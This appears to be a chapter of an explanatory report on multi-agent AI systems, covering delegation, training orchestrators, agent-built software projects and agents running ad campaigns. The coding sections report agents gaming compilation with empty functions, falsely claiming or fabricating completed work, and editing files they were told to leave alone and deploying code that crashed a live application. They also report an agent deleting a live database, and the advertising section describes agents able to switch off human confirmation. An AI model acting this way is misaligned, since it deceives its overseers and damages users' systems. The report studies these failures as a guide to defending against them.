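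This approach bases the plan on what the agent has found, but it delays parallel work on jobs whose parts are obvious from the start. The agent also rarely divides a task. With the model Qwen3.7-Plus, GAD divided only 2 of the 89 Terminal-Bench tasks.

### How a goal gets lost on the way down

Suppose the payroll orchestrator summarises the request in its plan as "compare providers on price and coverage", which leaves out the notice period. A worker told to "find the lowest price from Provider 3" discovers that a three-year contract earns a large discount, and correctly reports the discounted price. The orchestrator, working from its own plan, recommends Provider 3. Every agent has followed its instructions, but the company can't leave for three years.

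A condition is more likely to be lost when a task passes through more layers of delegation. If each condition has a probability $q$ of being kept at each hand-off, and losses are independent, the chance that all $k$ conditions are kept through $d$ hand-offs is $q^{kd}$. With a 95% chance per hand-off, five conditions are all kept through three hand-offs only 46% of the time.

*Goal-Aware Dynamic Multi-Agent Collaboration for Long-Horizon Tasks* audited agents' steps against the original goal and found that agents in multi-agent systems went off track two to five times as often as a single agent. Nearly all of the off-track steps repeated something an agent had already tried. The audit is therefore good evidence that agents lose track of the team's progress, but it doesn't show much about how often a condition such as the notice period disappears.

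GAD addresses both problems by choosing what goes into each agent's context. Every agent receives the original instruction along with its own goal and conditions, so the payroll worker would still see the condition that the orchestrator dropped from its summary. Each agent also gets its seven most recent records, the checked results of any tasks it depends on, and up to six other relevant results from a search of the team's shared collection.

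The table gives the share of tasks completed with Claude Sonnet 4.6. The researchers switched off GAD's goal tracking and its division of work one at a time to see which parts mattered.

| Arrangement | Terminal-Bench 2.1 (89 tasks) | Hard programming tasks (51) |
|---|---|---|
| Best single agent | 57.3% | 64.7% |
| Best other team | 65.2% | 43.1% |
| GAD without goal tracking | 69.7% | 58.8% |
| GAD without division of work | 67.4% | 52.9% |
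| Full GAD | 71.9% | 66.7% |

GAD solved one more of the hard programming tasks than the best single agent, which could easily be luck. On Terminal-Bench it solved 13 more, but it still solved nine more when it could not divide the work at all, so most of that advantage must come from something else, perhaps the separate review of results. Scores also depended heavily on the harness, the software around the model. On the programming tasks, single agents running the same model scored from 27.5% to 64.7%.

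There is less evidence that GAD keeps agents to their goals. About 10% of its agents' steps strayed from the assigned subtask, compared with 15% for ordinary workers and 38% for the team with fixed roles, but these figures come from only seven tasks. The measure would also miss the failure in the payroll example. The worker who reported the three-year discount kept entirely to its subtask, so it would count as a success.

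GAD did at least use fewer tokens than most other teams, typically about 50,000 compared with 105,000 to 170,000 on Terminal-Bench tasks that both solved. This is largely because it works as a single agent whenever a task doesn't need dividing.

### Training models to divide work

Anthropic's rules on the number of workers made up for a weakness in the models of 2025. As Epoch AI expected, developers have since begun training models to decide how many workers to start and how to divide a task. Moonshot AI has explained its method in the most detail.

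*Kimi K2.5* (2026), the Kimi Team's technical report on Moonshot AI's model of the same name, describes "parallel-agent reinforcement learning". In reinforcement learning, a model attempts many tasks, and training makes the behaviour that earned a high reward more likely. Here the training changes only the orchestrator, while the workers are fixed copies of an earlier version of the model.

Training only the orchestrator and keeping the workers fixed avoids having to decide which agent deserves the reward. That is hard to tell from the final result, because a team can reach the right answer despite a careless worker or fail despite several good ones. If only the orchestrator can change, training has to improve how it assigns work to the workers it has. But the workers don't learn to be better teammates, for example by asking questions when their instructions are vague.

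The reward has three parts, with weights $w_1$ and $w_2$:

$$r = w_1\,r_{\text{parallel}} + w_2\,r_{\text{finish}} + r_{\text{performance}}$$

The last part of the reward measures how well the team did the whole task. When this was the only reward, the orchestrator tended to do everything itself, because it had little incentive to discover that delegating could work better. The first part therefore rewards it for starting workers. But the orchestrator could earn that reward by starting dozens of workers with nothing useful to do, so the second part rewards the share of subtasks that workers complete. The weights on the first two parts fall to zero during training, so by the end, delegating increases the orchestrator's reward only if it improves the result.

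An orchestrator might still collect the second part by handing out trivial subtasks that are easy to finish. The Kimi Team discourages this by limiting "critical steps", a measure based on the critical path. If the work proceeds in stages, with $S_{\text{main}}$ steps by the orchestrator in each stage and $S_i$ by worker $i$, then

$$\text{critical steps} = \sum_{\text{stages}} \left( S_{\text{main}} + \max_i S_i \right)$$

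Suppose the orchestrator takes one step and three workers take 4, 6 and 20. The stage counts as 21 critical steps, the orchestrator's one plus the slowest worker's 20. Adding ten workers with trivial jobs leaves the count at 21, but splitting the longest job into two halves of 10 reduces it to 11. The orchestrator therefore does best by shortening the slowest branch. Because the other workers' steps don't count, the measure encourages speed but doesn't limit the total bill.

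The training tasks also favour dividing the work, although they don't include instructions to do so. Some require searching many independent sources, and others involve reading long documents or downloading many files. A single agent would struggle to finish them within its step limit.

On BrowseComp, the resulting team scored 78.4%, while a single K2.5 agent scored 60.6%. This gap overstates the team's advantage, because a single agent scored 74.9% when its software managed its context window. On WideSearch, which tests broad searches across many sources, the team scored 79.0% and the single agent 72.7%, and the team reached a given score 3 to 4.5 times as fast. These comparisons don't separate the benefit of learning to delegate from the benefit of having more agents. Moonshot AI says its April 2026 version can run up to 300 workers at once, and that a team typically costs a user several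 times as much as a single agent.

OpenAI has said less about its methods. The company says it trained GPT-5.6 to divide work among parallel agents where appropriate. *Multi-agent*, a page in OpenAI's developer documentation, describes a test feature with an orchestrator and parallel workers. According to OpenAI's guide to the model, the "ultra" setting in ChatGPT works the same way.

OpenAI's Noam Brown has described training models alongside other agents, which goes further than delegation from one main agent because it encourages the models to reach objectives together. Brown called this "a very difficult thing to train", according to Understanding AI. Earlier models had learned to reason alone, and messages from other agents disrupted their reasoning. He credited the improvement since then mostly to more general and powerful models and did not say what else had changed. Unlike Moonshot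 AI's method, this approach could teach every member of a team to cooperate. But without details of the reward, it's hard to tell what OpenAI's models have learned to do when cooperation conflicts with a user's instructions.

These advances have changed some people's views on how much of a multi-agent system people need to design. Ethan Mollick, who teaches and researches management, writes in *The Dot and the Swarm*, published in One Useful Thing, that he had expected people would need to organise agents much as they would build a company. He now thinks he was wrong and that AI can learn to organise work, as it can learn other skills.

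Recent models can still divide work badly. Tom's Hardware's *AI agent swarms unleashed in Minecraft to ‘build a thriving civilization’* reports an informal test in which 50 agents running GPT-6.1 Sol had three hours to build a civilisation in Minecraft. Four of the agents spent 11 minutes appointing a "sole fertilizer operator" to use a single piece of bone meal on a single block of wheat. One run is weak evidence of how often this happens, but limiting how many agents can work on a small task would have prevented this case.

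## Building an application from a short description

Five reports on payroll providers can sit side by side even if their authors never agreed on anything. The parts of an application have to run together as one program, so a worker's private assumption can break another worker's part. Suppose a community tool library sends this request:

> Members should be able to see which tools are free, reserve one for up to a week, and get a reminder the day before it is due back. Staff need a list of overdue tools. We have 300 members and an old spreadsheet of loans.

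### From the request to a running application

The orchestrator first turns the paragraph into a specification, a list of what the program must do. As with the payroll request, this raises questions that only the user can settle, such as whether a member with an overdue tool can reserve another one, or whether someone can collect a drill on the day it is due back. Agents also tend to neglect whatever the specification omits. When the programming-tool company Cursor had agents build a web browser, its engineer Wilson Lin assumed they would keep it reasonably fast. They did so only after he added explicit instructions and time limits, as he explains in *Towards self-driving codebases*.

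The next step is the data model, which sets out what records the application keeps. The library's four identical drills could be one record with a quantity of four, or four separate records. If the worker on reservations uses one record and the worker on overdue tools uses four, staff will know that a drill is missing but not who has it. Slides on parallel agents from UT Austin include this case of two tasks deciding the same unsettled data model. One agent should therefore settle the model before any workers start. A person should also approve it then, because it will be much harder to change once the application holds 300 members' loans.

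Three workers can then build the reservation page, the staff list and the reminders at the same time. Each has its own copy of the code and saves its changes in batches called commits. A program called Git keeps the history and merges the copies. The reminder worker needs to know what happens to a cancelled reservation, and the reservation worker reports that cancelling deletes the record. The reminder worker relies on that claim and writes code that sends an email for every record. Later, the reservation worker decides to keep cancelled records, marked as cancelled, so that staff can see them. Members who cancel will then get reminders to return tools they never borrowed.

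Git reports a merge conflict when two copies change the same lines, but these workers edited different files, so Git combines their changes without warning. Catching the mistake requires a test that cancels a reservation and then checks the outgoing email.

Agents usually write the tests as well. If the reservation worker writes the tests for its own code, any misreading of the specification will probably end up in both. An agent that has seen only the specification is a better choice for writing them, though it too relies on the orchestrator's version of what the library wanted. Staff can read a list of tests much faster than they can read the code, and they should also try the application themselves.

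The last step is release, which means putting the program on a server and copying in the old loans. Mistakes now affect real members and cost money. *What Breaks When LLMs Code?* (Al Hasan and Biswas, 2026) describes a developer who asked a coding agent to set up cloud hosting for a small dataset. The agent chose a database that cost $375 a month and gave no warning. Six months later the developer received a $2,400 bill for something that should have cost about $30. At the library, a person should approve the hosting cost and the timing of the release, and keep a backup that the agents cannot change.

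### Four large projects

Developers have published accounts of agents building much larger programs.

| Project | Agents | Time | Cost of running the models | What people did | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cursor's web browser | About 2,000 at peak | About a week for the longest run | Trillions of tokens, with no price given | Rewrote the instructions between runs | Displays simple pages, with visible faults |
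| Cursor's rebuild of the SQLite database | No total given | 4 hours to pass 73% to 85% of the tests, longer to pass all | $1,339 to $10,565 | Designed the system and reviewed the code afterwards | Passes every query in one large test suite |
| Anthropic's C compiler | 16 | Two weeks | Just under $20,000 | One researcher built the tests and the harness | Compiles the Linux kernel, but produces slow programs |
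| Bun, translated into the language Rust | About 64 at peak | 11 days | About $165,000 | One engineer supervised almost throughout | Passed its whole test suite, with 19 known new bugs, since fixed |

In every case the developers report their own results. Outsiders have tested the browser and confirmed that Bun's new version is in use, but most of the figures have no other source. Cursor sells programming agents, and Anthropic owns Bun and sells the model behind the last two projects. Companies also have little reason to publish a run that produced nothing.

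### A browser from two thousand agents

In his first design for the browser, Lin gave all the agents equal roles and one shared file for coordinating. Agents locked the file for too long or failed to unlock it, so 20 agents got about as much done as one to three. They also avoided difficult tasks, since no agent was responsible for them.

The design Lin kept has planners and workers. A root planner is responsible for the whole goal and hands parts of it to other planners, which can divide their parts again. Planners write no code. A worker carries out one task on its own copy of the code, without information about the wider system, and then sends the planner that requested the task one report describing the work, any concerns and any departures from the plan. Lin had also tried an agent that checked everything before merging, but he removed it because hundreds of workers were waiting for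 it.

Lin told the independent programmer Simon Willison in an interview, *Wilson Lin on FastRender* (2026), that once a run had started, he could stop it but not redirect it. He also let the agents commit code with small errors. When he had required every commit to be correct, a single typo could stall the whole system while many agents tried to fix it at once. Lin reports that with the looser rule, the error rate stayed low and steady.

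A programmer outside the company, embedding-shapes (2026), reports in *Cursor's latest "browser experiment" implied success without evidence* that trying to compile the browser (turn its code into a program that can run) produced 34 errors. None of the last 100 commits the programmer checked compiled cleanly. Both accounts could be accurate, because agents that fix each error quickly but keep adding new ones may never leave the code free of errors. Lin suggests regularly taking a snapshot of the code and having an agent clean it up before release.

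Cursor soon repaired the build. Willison then opened several pages and reported in *Scaling long-running autonomous coding* (2026) that they were legible and mostly correct, apart from faults such as a huge plus sign near Google's search button. JavaScript, which makes web pages interactive, did not work, because an agent had switched it off while other agents were still building support for it. According to Goldman's *Cursor used a swarm of AI agents powered by OpenAI* (2026), one of Cursor's engineers said he "wouldn't download it and delete Chrome today".

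The critic then built a browser in three days with a single agent. Willison (2026) reports in *One Human + One Agent = One Browser From Scratch* that it also displays web pages, with 20,000 lines of code compared with about 1.6 million in Cursor's. Cursor's project was far more ambitious and mainly an experiment in coordination, and a person guided the single agent throughout. Still, building a browser for basic pages did not require two thousand agents.

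### The cost of different model mixes

Cursor later redesigned its system and had it rebuild SQLite, a widely used database program, from its 835-page manual alone. The agents had no access to the original code, its tests or the internet. Cursor then scored the result on millions of database queries with known answers, and the agents did not know these tests existed.

Lin's *Agent swarms and the new model economics* compares four combinations of models. GPT-5.5 did both the planning and the work in one, and Grok 4.5 did both in another. In the other two, Claude Opus 4.8 or Claude Fable 5 did the planning, and Cursor's cheaper Composer 2.5 did the work. After four hours, the new system passed between 73% and 85% of the tests, depending on the models, and the old system passed between 11% and 77%. All four combinations later reached 100% with the new system.

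| Models | Planners | Workers | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 in both roles | $1,192 | $9,373 | $10,565 |
| Opus 4.8 planning, Composer 2.5 working | $928 | $411 | $1,339 |

The planners cost about the same in both, so nearly all the saving came from the cheaper workers. Lin favours the strongest model for planning, as Anthropic does in its research system, because only a few moments in a large job need it, such as the first division of the work and the main design decisions.

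However, a cheaper planner doesn't always make the whole job cheaper. Fable 5 cost slightly less as a planner than Opus 4.8 because it used far fewer tokens, but its workers used several times as many tokens as Opus's, and the run cost substantially more. Lin appears to have run each combination only once, so some of these differences could be chance. He also left out GPT-5.6 Sol, which got into runaway spirals with prompts that suited the other models. Cursor has a commercial interest in showing that its cheap model is good enough.

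The test suite checks whether the database gives the right answers, which is a large part of what a database does, but a program could pass and still lose data in a power cut. Cursor reviewed the runs for cheating and published one version of the code, from a run with Opus 4.8 alone. Lin says only that this version looks great at an initial glance. Cursor graded that run only informally, so outsiders can't use the code to check the four scores.

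### Working towards a known answer

In *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes*, Carlini describes how 16 agents running Claude Opus 4.6 built a C compiler, a program that translates the code people write into instructions a computer can run. No orchestrator assigned tasks, so the agents chose their own. An agent claimed a task by adding a text file with the task's name to a shared folder. If two agents tried to claim the same task, Git forced the second to choose another.

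This worked well while there were hundreds of failing tests, because each agent could take a different one. Then the agents tried to compile the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system, which was effectively a single task. All 16 ran into the same bug, fixed it and overwrote one another's fixes.

Carlini got the agents working productively again by using GCC, an established compiler he could trust, as a reference. His harness compiled most of the kernel's files, chosen at random, with GCC and the rest with the new compiler. If the resulting kernel worked, the new compiler had handled its files correctly. If it failed, the harness could switch some of those files to GCC and try again to narrow down where the bug was. Each agent now had different files, so it could work on a different bug. Some failures appeared only when the new compiler handled two particular files together, so the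 agents also had to search for such pairs.

The finished compiler passes 99% of the tests in most compiler test suites. It still relies on GCC for one stage of starting Linux on ordinary PC processors, and the programs it produces run less efficiently than those GCC produces with all optimisations turned off. Towards the end, new features kept breaking old ones, and Carlini tried hard to fix several of the remaining faults but didn't fully succeed. The slides from UT Austin include a sensible caution that the experiment doesn't make sixteen agents the normal size for a coding team.

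The translation of Bun, a tool for running JavaScript programs outside a browser, had an even better reference: the original program, which already worked. Bun's creator wanted to move 535,496 lines of code from the language Zig to Rust, whose compiler rejects many of the memory errors that were causing crashes. In *Rewriting Bun in Rust*, Sumner (2026) describes spending about three hours with Claude before the translation, working out how each Zig pattern should look in Rust. He tried the method on 3 files before applying it to all 1,448.

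The work ran as about 50 automated loops. In a typical loop, one agent made a change, two others looked for reasons it was wrong, and a fourth applied the corrections. The reviewers saw only the change, not the first agent's reasoning. Once the agents had translated every file, the compiler listed about 16,000 errors, which the agents divided among themselves. They then worked through the failing tests.

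Sumner watched the loops for most of the 11 days. When agents kept making the same mistake, he had the loop's instructions changed instead of correcting the code by hand. He checked that the tests were really running before he accepted the new version, and he waited longer before releasing it. He thinks three engineers who knew the code would have needed about a year, though nobody has tested that estimate.

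Anthropic's Claude Code has run on the Rust version of Bun since June 2026. Willison (2026) found evidence of this in his own installation, which contained the number of a Bun version not yet formally released. Everyday use by many people is a more demanding check than a test suite that the agents had spent days trying to pass.

### Why most applications are harder

In the compiler and Bun projects, software could automatically check whether the agents' work was correct. Bun's tests make over a million checks, and because they are written in TypeScript, they could run on the Rust version without changes. The SQLite project is a partial exception. Its agents never saw the tests, but they had an unusually exact manual, and the models had probably seen SQLite's public code in training. Cursor still needed the tests to find out whether the agents had succeeded.

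The browser project had less material to work from, mainly published web standards and sample screenshots, and its result was the weakest. It was also the largest job and used older models than the SQLite project, so the lack of tests may not be the main reason.

A new application usually has neither a test suite nor an older program to compare it with, because nobody has yet decided exactly what it should do. The tool library does have its spreadsheet, so an agent could feed last year's loans into the application and check that it marks the same tools as overdue. But the spreadsheet doesn't show when a reminder should go out, so staff would have to write some examples, including what should happen after a cancellation.

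Weak tests are risky because agents will work towards whatever passes the tests. Carlini warns that unless the check is nearly perfect, the agents will solve the wrong problem. Even Bun's tests missed a placeholder number that one agent had filled in and nobody replaced. It cut the number of long filenames Bun could handle from 8.4 million to about 270,000, and some real projects needed more.

### Conflicting edits and duplicated work

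How often agents' edits conflict depends mostly on how well the work is divided. Cursor ran its old and new systems on SQLite with the same model, Grok 4.5. The old system produced more than 70,000 merge conflicts in the less than two hours before Cursor stopped it. The new one produced fewer than a thousand in four hours. In the old run, 1,173 agents edited the same file, which accounted for 7,771 of the conflicts.

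The old system had also made commits about 70 times as fast, so the number of commits is a bad measure of progress. Most of its commits probably came from agents undoing or repeating one another's work.

Lin found that workers handled conflicts badly and tended to either overwrite the other agent's change or give up their own. The new system passes each conflict to a separate agent that has no stake in either version. When a file grows so large that many agents need it, the system blocks further changes until another agent has split it up. These measures help with collisions between edits, but two planners can also disagree about the design and keep changing the same files back and forth. Cursor therefore has planners record their decisions in shared documents, and code that depends on a decision must refer to the document.

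Agents can interfere with each other even when they edit different files. Two minutes into the full translation of Bun, one agent ran a Git command that sets aside all uncommitted changes in a folder, including those of other agents. Another then restored a set of changes, and a third deleted everything uncommitted. Sumner banned these commands and divided the agents among four copies of the code, since a copy for each agent would have filled the disk. The ban was only an instruction, but for tests that could crash the machine, he wanted "stronger isolation than 'please'" and had the operating system limit memory and processor use, although the machine still crashed several times.

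Duplicated work causes no conflict, because each agent writes its version in a new place. In Cursor's SQLite runs with Grok 4.5, the old system ended up with 54 packages of code, three of them for the same database language, while the new system ended up with nine. With Fable 5 planning, both systems eventually passed every test, but the old one used 64,305 lines of code and the new one 9,908. The tests couldn't detect this difference, but people maintaining the program would notice it, since a bug in duplicated code has to be fixed in several places.

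Carlini had one agent merge duplicates after they appeared. Cursor tries to prevent them by having planners make design decisions before they delegate, so that agents on different branches of the work don't each settle the same question. In the tool library, a planner would decide how to record the four drills before starting the workers.

Agents can also be too careful with shared code. Cursor's agents avoided changing central parts of the program even when those parts needed changing. Cursor now lets a worker deliberately change these parts in ways that break other code, if the worker leaves a comment explaining why. Code that relied on the old version then fails to compile, and the agents responsible for that code find the comment and update their parts.

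### Passing tests and false reports

When Sumner asked for all of Bun's packages to compile, the agents replaced functions that had errors with empty ones, which compiled but did nothing. The agents also wrote long comments justifying their workarounds. Sumner told the reviewers to reject any workaround that needed a paragraph to defend it, and within a few hours the agents had stopped. Sumner could easily correct this because he was reading the output. An orchestrator that checked only whether the code compiled would have accepted the empty functions.

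An agent may also report work it never did. Al Hasan and Biswas searched 16,586 problem reports about 13 coding models and tools, and confirmed 547 safety failures during ordinary use. In 86 of them, an agent claimed without evidence to have done or investigated something, which the researchers call "deception". In 53, the agent produced false evidence, such as an invented test log, which they call "fabrication". They use both words to describe what the agent wrote and make no claim about its intent. An incident can have several labels, so the two figures may overlap.

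These numbers don't measure how often coding agents make false claims. People file a report when something has gone wrong, and nobody knows how many tasks went well or how many false claims went unnoticed. The numbers do show that an agent's written statement, even with a log attached, does not prove that a task is finished.

In most of these cases, the report went to a developer who could look at the code, but in a multi-agent system it often goes to a planner that will assign more work based on it. An earlier version of Cursor's browser system had one agent plan, delegate, review and decide when the job was complete, and it sometimes declared success too early. Lin attributed this to giving the agent too many roles. A simple defence is to have the harness run the tests itself and list the changed files, so that the planner doesn't depend on the worker's description.

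### A live application that stopped working

One report collected by Al Hasan and Biswas shows how several of these failures can combine. In September 2025, a developer asked an agent running Claude Sonnet 4.5 to patch an application that people were already using. The developer told it to add new code and leave all existing code alone. The agent changed a configuration file anyway, and the application would not start.

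When the developer objected, the agent claimed to have restored the file and reported that a comparison showed no changes, but the changes were still there. The agent also added a software library without checking whether it would work on the hosting service. It then declared the job complete and uploaded the code before the developer had verified it, and the library crashed the live application.

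The developer had to urgently roll back to the earlier version. Finding and repairing the damage took several hours, some features that had worked before were broken, and the developer lost trust in the tool. This is the developer's own account. The application had an earlier version to return to, but deleted data is harder to recover if there is no backup. Al Hasan and Biswas also mention an agent from the company Replit that deleted a live database when nobody was supposed to change the code.

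The September case involved only one agent, and its user was paying attention. A second agent, told that the file was back to normal, would probably have started the next task. Comparing the file with its last saved version would have exposed the false claim in seconds, and a trial run on a private copy of the hosting service would probably have revealed the faulty library before any users were affected. Neither check requires a better model, but the developer needs to set them up so that the agent can't release anything without them.

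## Running an advertising campaign from a goal and a budget

If a coding agent makes a bad change, Git can restore the old version. An agent that buys advertising finds out whether it chose well only after it has spent the money. Suppose an online shop gives its agents this job:

> Sell as many raincoats as you can this month. You have $10,000 for advertising.

### From a goal to a campaign

The agents first need a measure of success. The instruction is to make as many sales as possible, but the owner presumably wants a profit. If the shop makes $90 on each coat before advertising, an agent that spends $100 on advertising per sale follows the instruction but loses the shop $10 on each coat. The owner could prevent this by setting a maximum advertising cost per sale.

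Sales may also be too rare or too slow for the software to learn from, so agents often work towards a substitute, or proxy measure, such as clicks. *Introducing Ads CLI* (Holstein, Mayberry and colleagues, 2026) presents a Meta tool that lets developers and AI agents manage campaigns through typed commands. Its sample campaign has sales as the objective, but the settings tell Meta's software to look for people likely to click on a link, and Meta charges for displaying the ad. An agent that copied these settings could get many clicks from people who never buy a coat.

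An agent can then specify an audience, such as cyclists in rainy cities, or let the platform's software find people who resemble earlier buyers. The agent can also write dozens of versions of an ad and drop the ones that do badly.

Platforms sell much of their advertising space through auctions that take place while a page loads. The most the shop should pay to show an ad once is

$$v = m \times p$$

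where $m$ is the profit on a sale before advertising and $p$ is the probability that showing the ad causes a sale. With a profit of $90 and a probability of 0.2%, showing the ad is worth 18 cents. In a simple auction where the highest bidder wins and pays the second-highest bid, the shop can safely bid the full 18 cents. Real platforms use more complicated rules, which also take account of the ad's quality.

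Nobody can approve these bids one by one. A person sets the budget and perhaps a maximum bid. Software estimates $p$ from earlier results, so if those results are wrong, the bids will be wrong too.

To measure the results, the software has to connect sales with ads. Typically, a tag on the shop's website reports each purchase, and the platform checks whether the buyer recently saw or clicked on an ad. This method also counts people who would have bought a coat anyway. A randomised experiment avoids the problem by withholding the ad from some people at random and comparing what the two groups buy. In the last step, reallocation, an agent moves money to the channels that seem to be doing best, and the cycle starts again.

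### How much the platforms have automated

Social Media Today quotes Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, describing a service that would only require a business to connect its bank account. The business would need no images, target audience or measurement of its own, "except to be able to read the results that we spit out". In 2025 the Wall Street Journal reported, citing unnamed people, that Meta aimed to let brands fully create and target ads with AI by the end of 2026. According to Deccan Chronicle's *Meta Aims To Fully Automate Advertising With AI By 2026*, a brand would provide a product image and a budget, and Meta's software would make the ad, choose who sees it and suggest how to spend the money.

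By mid-2026 Meta had automated much of the work of running an advertising campaign. Patel (2026) announced in *ASC and AAC deprecation MAPI V25.0* that campaigns for sales, apps and leads would use Advantage+, Meta's automated setup, by default. EMARKETER's *Meta expands AI business assistant to all advertisers* describes Advantage+ as a suite for automating a campaign from end to end.

But in June 2026 Meta was still testing another tool, which would combine the planning, testing and improvement of ads. The trade publication PPC Land (2026) reported that Meta planned a broader release in the coming months. *Meta announces 'end-to-end' suite of AI advertising and marketing tools* (Hale, 2026) gave the impression that the system was ready and that advertisers would now need to supply only context and guidance. As of June, an advertiser could leave most of the steps to Meta, but Meta had not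 announced that it had reached the reported goal.

Google takes a similar approach, with more emphasis on approval. *Meet Ask Advisor, your new AI-powered collaborator* (2026) describes an orchestrator for a "team of expert agents" in different Google products. In its example, an advertiser asks for new customers for hair care products, and the system fetches the product details from one Google service and uses them to set up a campaign in another.

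The advisor can also create a campaign from scratch and recommend bids and budgets, which Google says the advertiser can apply in one click. Google also says that the advisor asks for approval before acting in an account, and its help page makes advertisers responsible for checking that suggestions are accurate before accepting them. But a click doesn't show that the advertiser has checked a suggestion, especially if they are using the advisor because they don't know much about advertising.

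Meta's command-line tool has a different safeguard. New campaigns start paused, so nothing goes live until the user is ready, according to Holstein and colleagues. But an agent with access to the tool can make the campaign live itself, and two options switch off all requests for confirmation. The pause therefore guarantees a human check only if the agent lacks permission to end it. This has mattered more since April 2026, when Meta began letting outside agents, including Anthropic's Claude, manage campaigns, as PPC Land reported.

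### An approval that nobody gave

Default settings can remove a human check without anyone deciding to remove it. In June 2026 an Instagram ad for the outdoor retailer REI showed a bicycle with two sets of handlebars. REI said that Meta had automatically enrolled it in an AI personalisation tool, which altered a supplier's photograph. According to PPC Land, this happened without REI's knowledge or consent, and the image circulated for about a week.

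TechSpot reported that the bicycle's maker had confirmed the original photograph came from its own shoot. The rider in the picture complained that the tool had changed the rider's face as well as the product. The OECD's *Meta AI Alters REI Bike Ad, Causing Consumer Backlash* (2026) lists the harms as customer confusion and damage to REI's reputation.

The photograph had passed from the maker to the retailer and then to the platform, where software changed it again. REI's staff could not have found the fault by checking the original. They needed to see the final version or know that the tool was on. Meta has since announced that it is testing a way for advertisers' teams to review changes to their ads, and a "brand memory" that learns a company's style from its existing ads. A picture that matches the company's style can still misrepresent the product.

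### What the performance figures show

Most of the performance figures come from the companies selling the ads. Meta reports an average of $4.13 in sales for every dollar that advertisers spent, 25% more than in 2022. According to PPC Land, the study covered more than a million campaigns over about a week in April 2026 and used randomised experiments, based on a method that academics developed. That makes it better evidence than a count of people who clicked and then bought. But Meta ran the study, and an average doesn't show what any one business can expect.

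The $4.13 is also revenue, not profit. A shop that keeps 20 cents of each dollar of sales after paying for its goods would earn about 83 cents from $4.13 in sales, so it would lose 17 cents on every dollar of advertising. It would need a margin of at least 24% to break even. The increase since 2022 doesn't isolate the effect of AI either, because Meta's platforms and advertisers also changed in other ways over those four years.

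EMARKETER also reports that Meta's AI assistant helped small businesses lower their advertising cost per result by 12%. This figure, too, appears to come from Meta, and a "result" can be something less valuable than a sale.

Search Engine Land reports a small test of an earlier version of Google's advisor by one outside practitioner. The advisor misdiagnosed problems with campaigns and referred to menus that no longer existed. It could only give instructions, although Google had said at the launch that it could apply changes once the user approved them. But it sometimes recommended turning off Google's default settings, which suggests that its advice wasn't aimed simply at selling more ads. A test by one practitioner can't show whether campaigns run by the advisor make more money than campaigns run by people.

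### How two sensible agents can waste a budget

At the raincoat shop, a measuring agent reports what each sale cost in advertising, and a buying agent decides where to spend. They start by putting $2,000 into each of two channels, X and Y.

A sale through X really costs $100, but the shop's website and its payment system both report each order from X, under different numbers. The measuring agent counts each order as two sales and reports a cost of $50 per sale. It correctly reports $80 for Y, so the buying agent puts the remaining $6,000 into X.

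| Spending | Amount | True sales | Reported sales |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test of X | $2,000 | 20 | 40 |
| Test of Y | $2,000 | 25 | 25 |
| Remaining money in X | $6,000 | 60 | 120 |
| **Total** | **$10,000** | **105** | **185** |
| Total if the remaining money had gone to Y | $10,000 | 120 | 140 |

Each coat makes a profit of $90 before advertising, so the 105 real sales bring in $9,450 and the campaign loses $550. Choosing Y would have made a profit of $800. The agents' report implies a profit of $6,650.

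Each agent acted sensibly on what it received. The measuring agent had two records with different numbers, and the buying agent chose the cheaper channel. A better model in the buying agent's role would make the same choice from the same report.

After the first $4,000 is spent, the average reported cost of a sale also falls, from about $62 to $54 by the end of the campaign, while the true average rises from $89 to $95. An orchestrator that judged the buying agent by the reported figures would conclude that the agent's decision had worked. It would have rated the right decision, choosing Y, less highly, because Y would have produced only 140 reported sales.

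The measuring agent doesn't have to count every sale twice to cause this mistake. If it overstates X's sales by a factor $k$, X appears cheaper than Y whenever

$$\frac{100}{k} < 80$$

so any overcount of more than 25% is enough. The same error can also affect the auctions. If the bidding software learns from the doubled count, it will estimate the chance of a sale at 0.4% instead of 0.2%, and bid up to 36 cents for an ad that is worth 18 cents.

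The shop could find the error by matching each reported sale to an order before it released the remaining $6,000. The 65 reported sales would match only 45 orders. Comparing totals might not be enough, because a shop that also sells hundreds of coats to people who never saw the ads would have more than 65 orders anyway.

### Why a campaign is harder to correct than a program

A program's tests usually finish within minutes, but an ad can take much longer to produce a sale. Someone who sees a raincoat ad on a sunny day may wait for a wet weekend to buy one. An agent that moves the budget after three days will favour channels whose customers buy quickly, even if another channel would produce more sales by the end of the month.

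The answer would also be noisy even if the measuring agent had counted correctly. If sales arrive at random, a channel that should produce 20 sales will often produce four or five more or fewer. After the two $2,000 tests, X would come out ahead about one time in five, even though Y is better. The shop would have to spend $14,400 testing each channel for the expected gap between them to be twice the typical random variation in that gap, which is more than its whole budget.

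Results from a small test may not hold for a larger campaign either. The most likely buyers tend to respond first, so later sales usually cost more. The 120 sales in the example depend on Y still costing $80 a sale with four times as much money. Even if its cost rose, Y would be the better choice as long as the extra $6,000 bought more than the 60 sales available from X.

The agents can't get back money they have spent, but spending the budget in instalments can limit the loss from a mistake. If the shop released another $2,000 for X and then discovered the double counting, it could put the last $4,000 into Y and finish with 115 sales, recovering two-thirds of the sales lost to the mistake. The campaign would be slower, and the shop would still need a way to notice the error at the end of the first instalment. Firm spending limits also stop an agent from using the whole budget before anyone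 checks.

Advertisers in the United States are also legally required to have evidence for their claims before publishing them, and an ad can be unlawful even if nobody intended to mislead. Holstein and colleagues' sample ad reads "50% off everything!". If the raincoat shop halves the price of most coats, and an agent summarises this for the copywriting agent as "half-price sale", the copywriting agent could then write that same line, and the shop would have made a false claim without intending to. The shop can change the text in seconds, but customers may already have acted on it.

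Choosing an audience can break the law too. US law prohibits housing ads that discriminate by race, for example. Software looking for the cheapest responses might exclude a group without being told to, and an agent that measures only cost per sale would not detect the exclusion.

### A shop with an AI manager

Some of the best-documented evidence about agents managing real money comes from Project Vend, which Anthropic ran with the AI safety company Andon Labs at a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office. In the first phase, Claude Sonnet 3.7 managed the shop alone under the name Claudius. According to the instructions quoted in Willison's *Project Vend*, Claudius had to make a profit and would go bankrupt if its balance fell below zero. It lost money, and staff talked it into selling them tungsten cubes well below cost.

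In the second phase described in Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025), newer models took over the shop, first Claude Sonnet 4 and then Sonnet 4.5. Claudius got software for tracking customers and orders, a web browser for checking prices, and an inventory system that always showed each item's purchase price. Claudius could also collect payment before ordering. Anthropic still did not let it pay suppliers itself, so that a person would be involved in every purchase.

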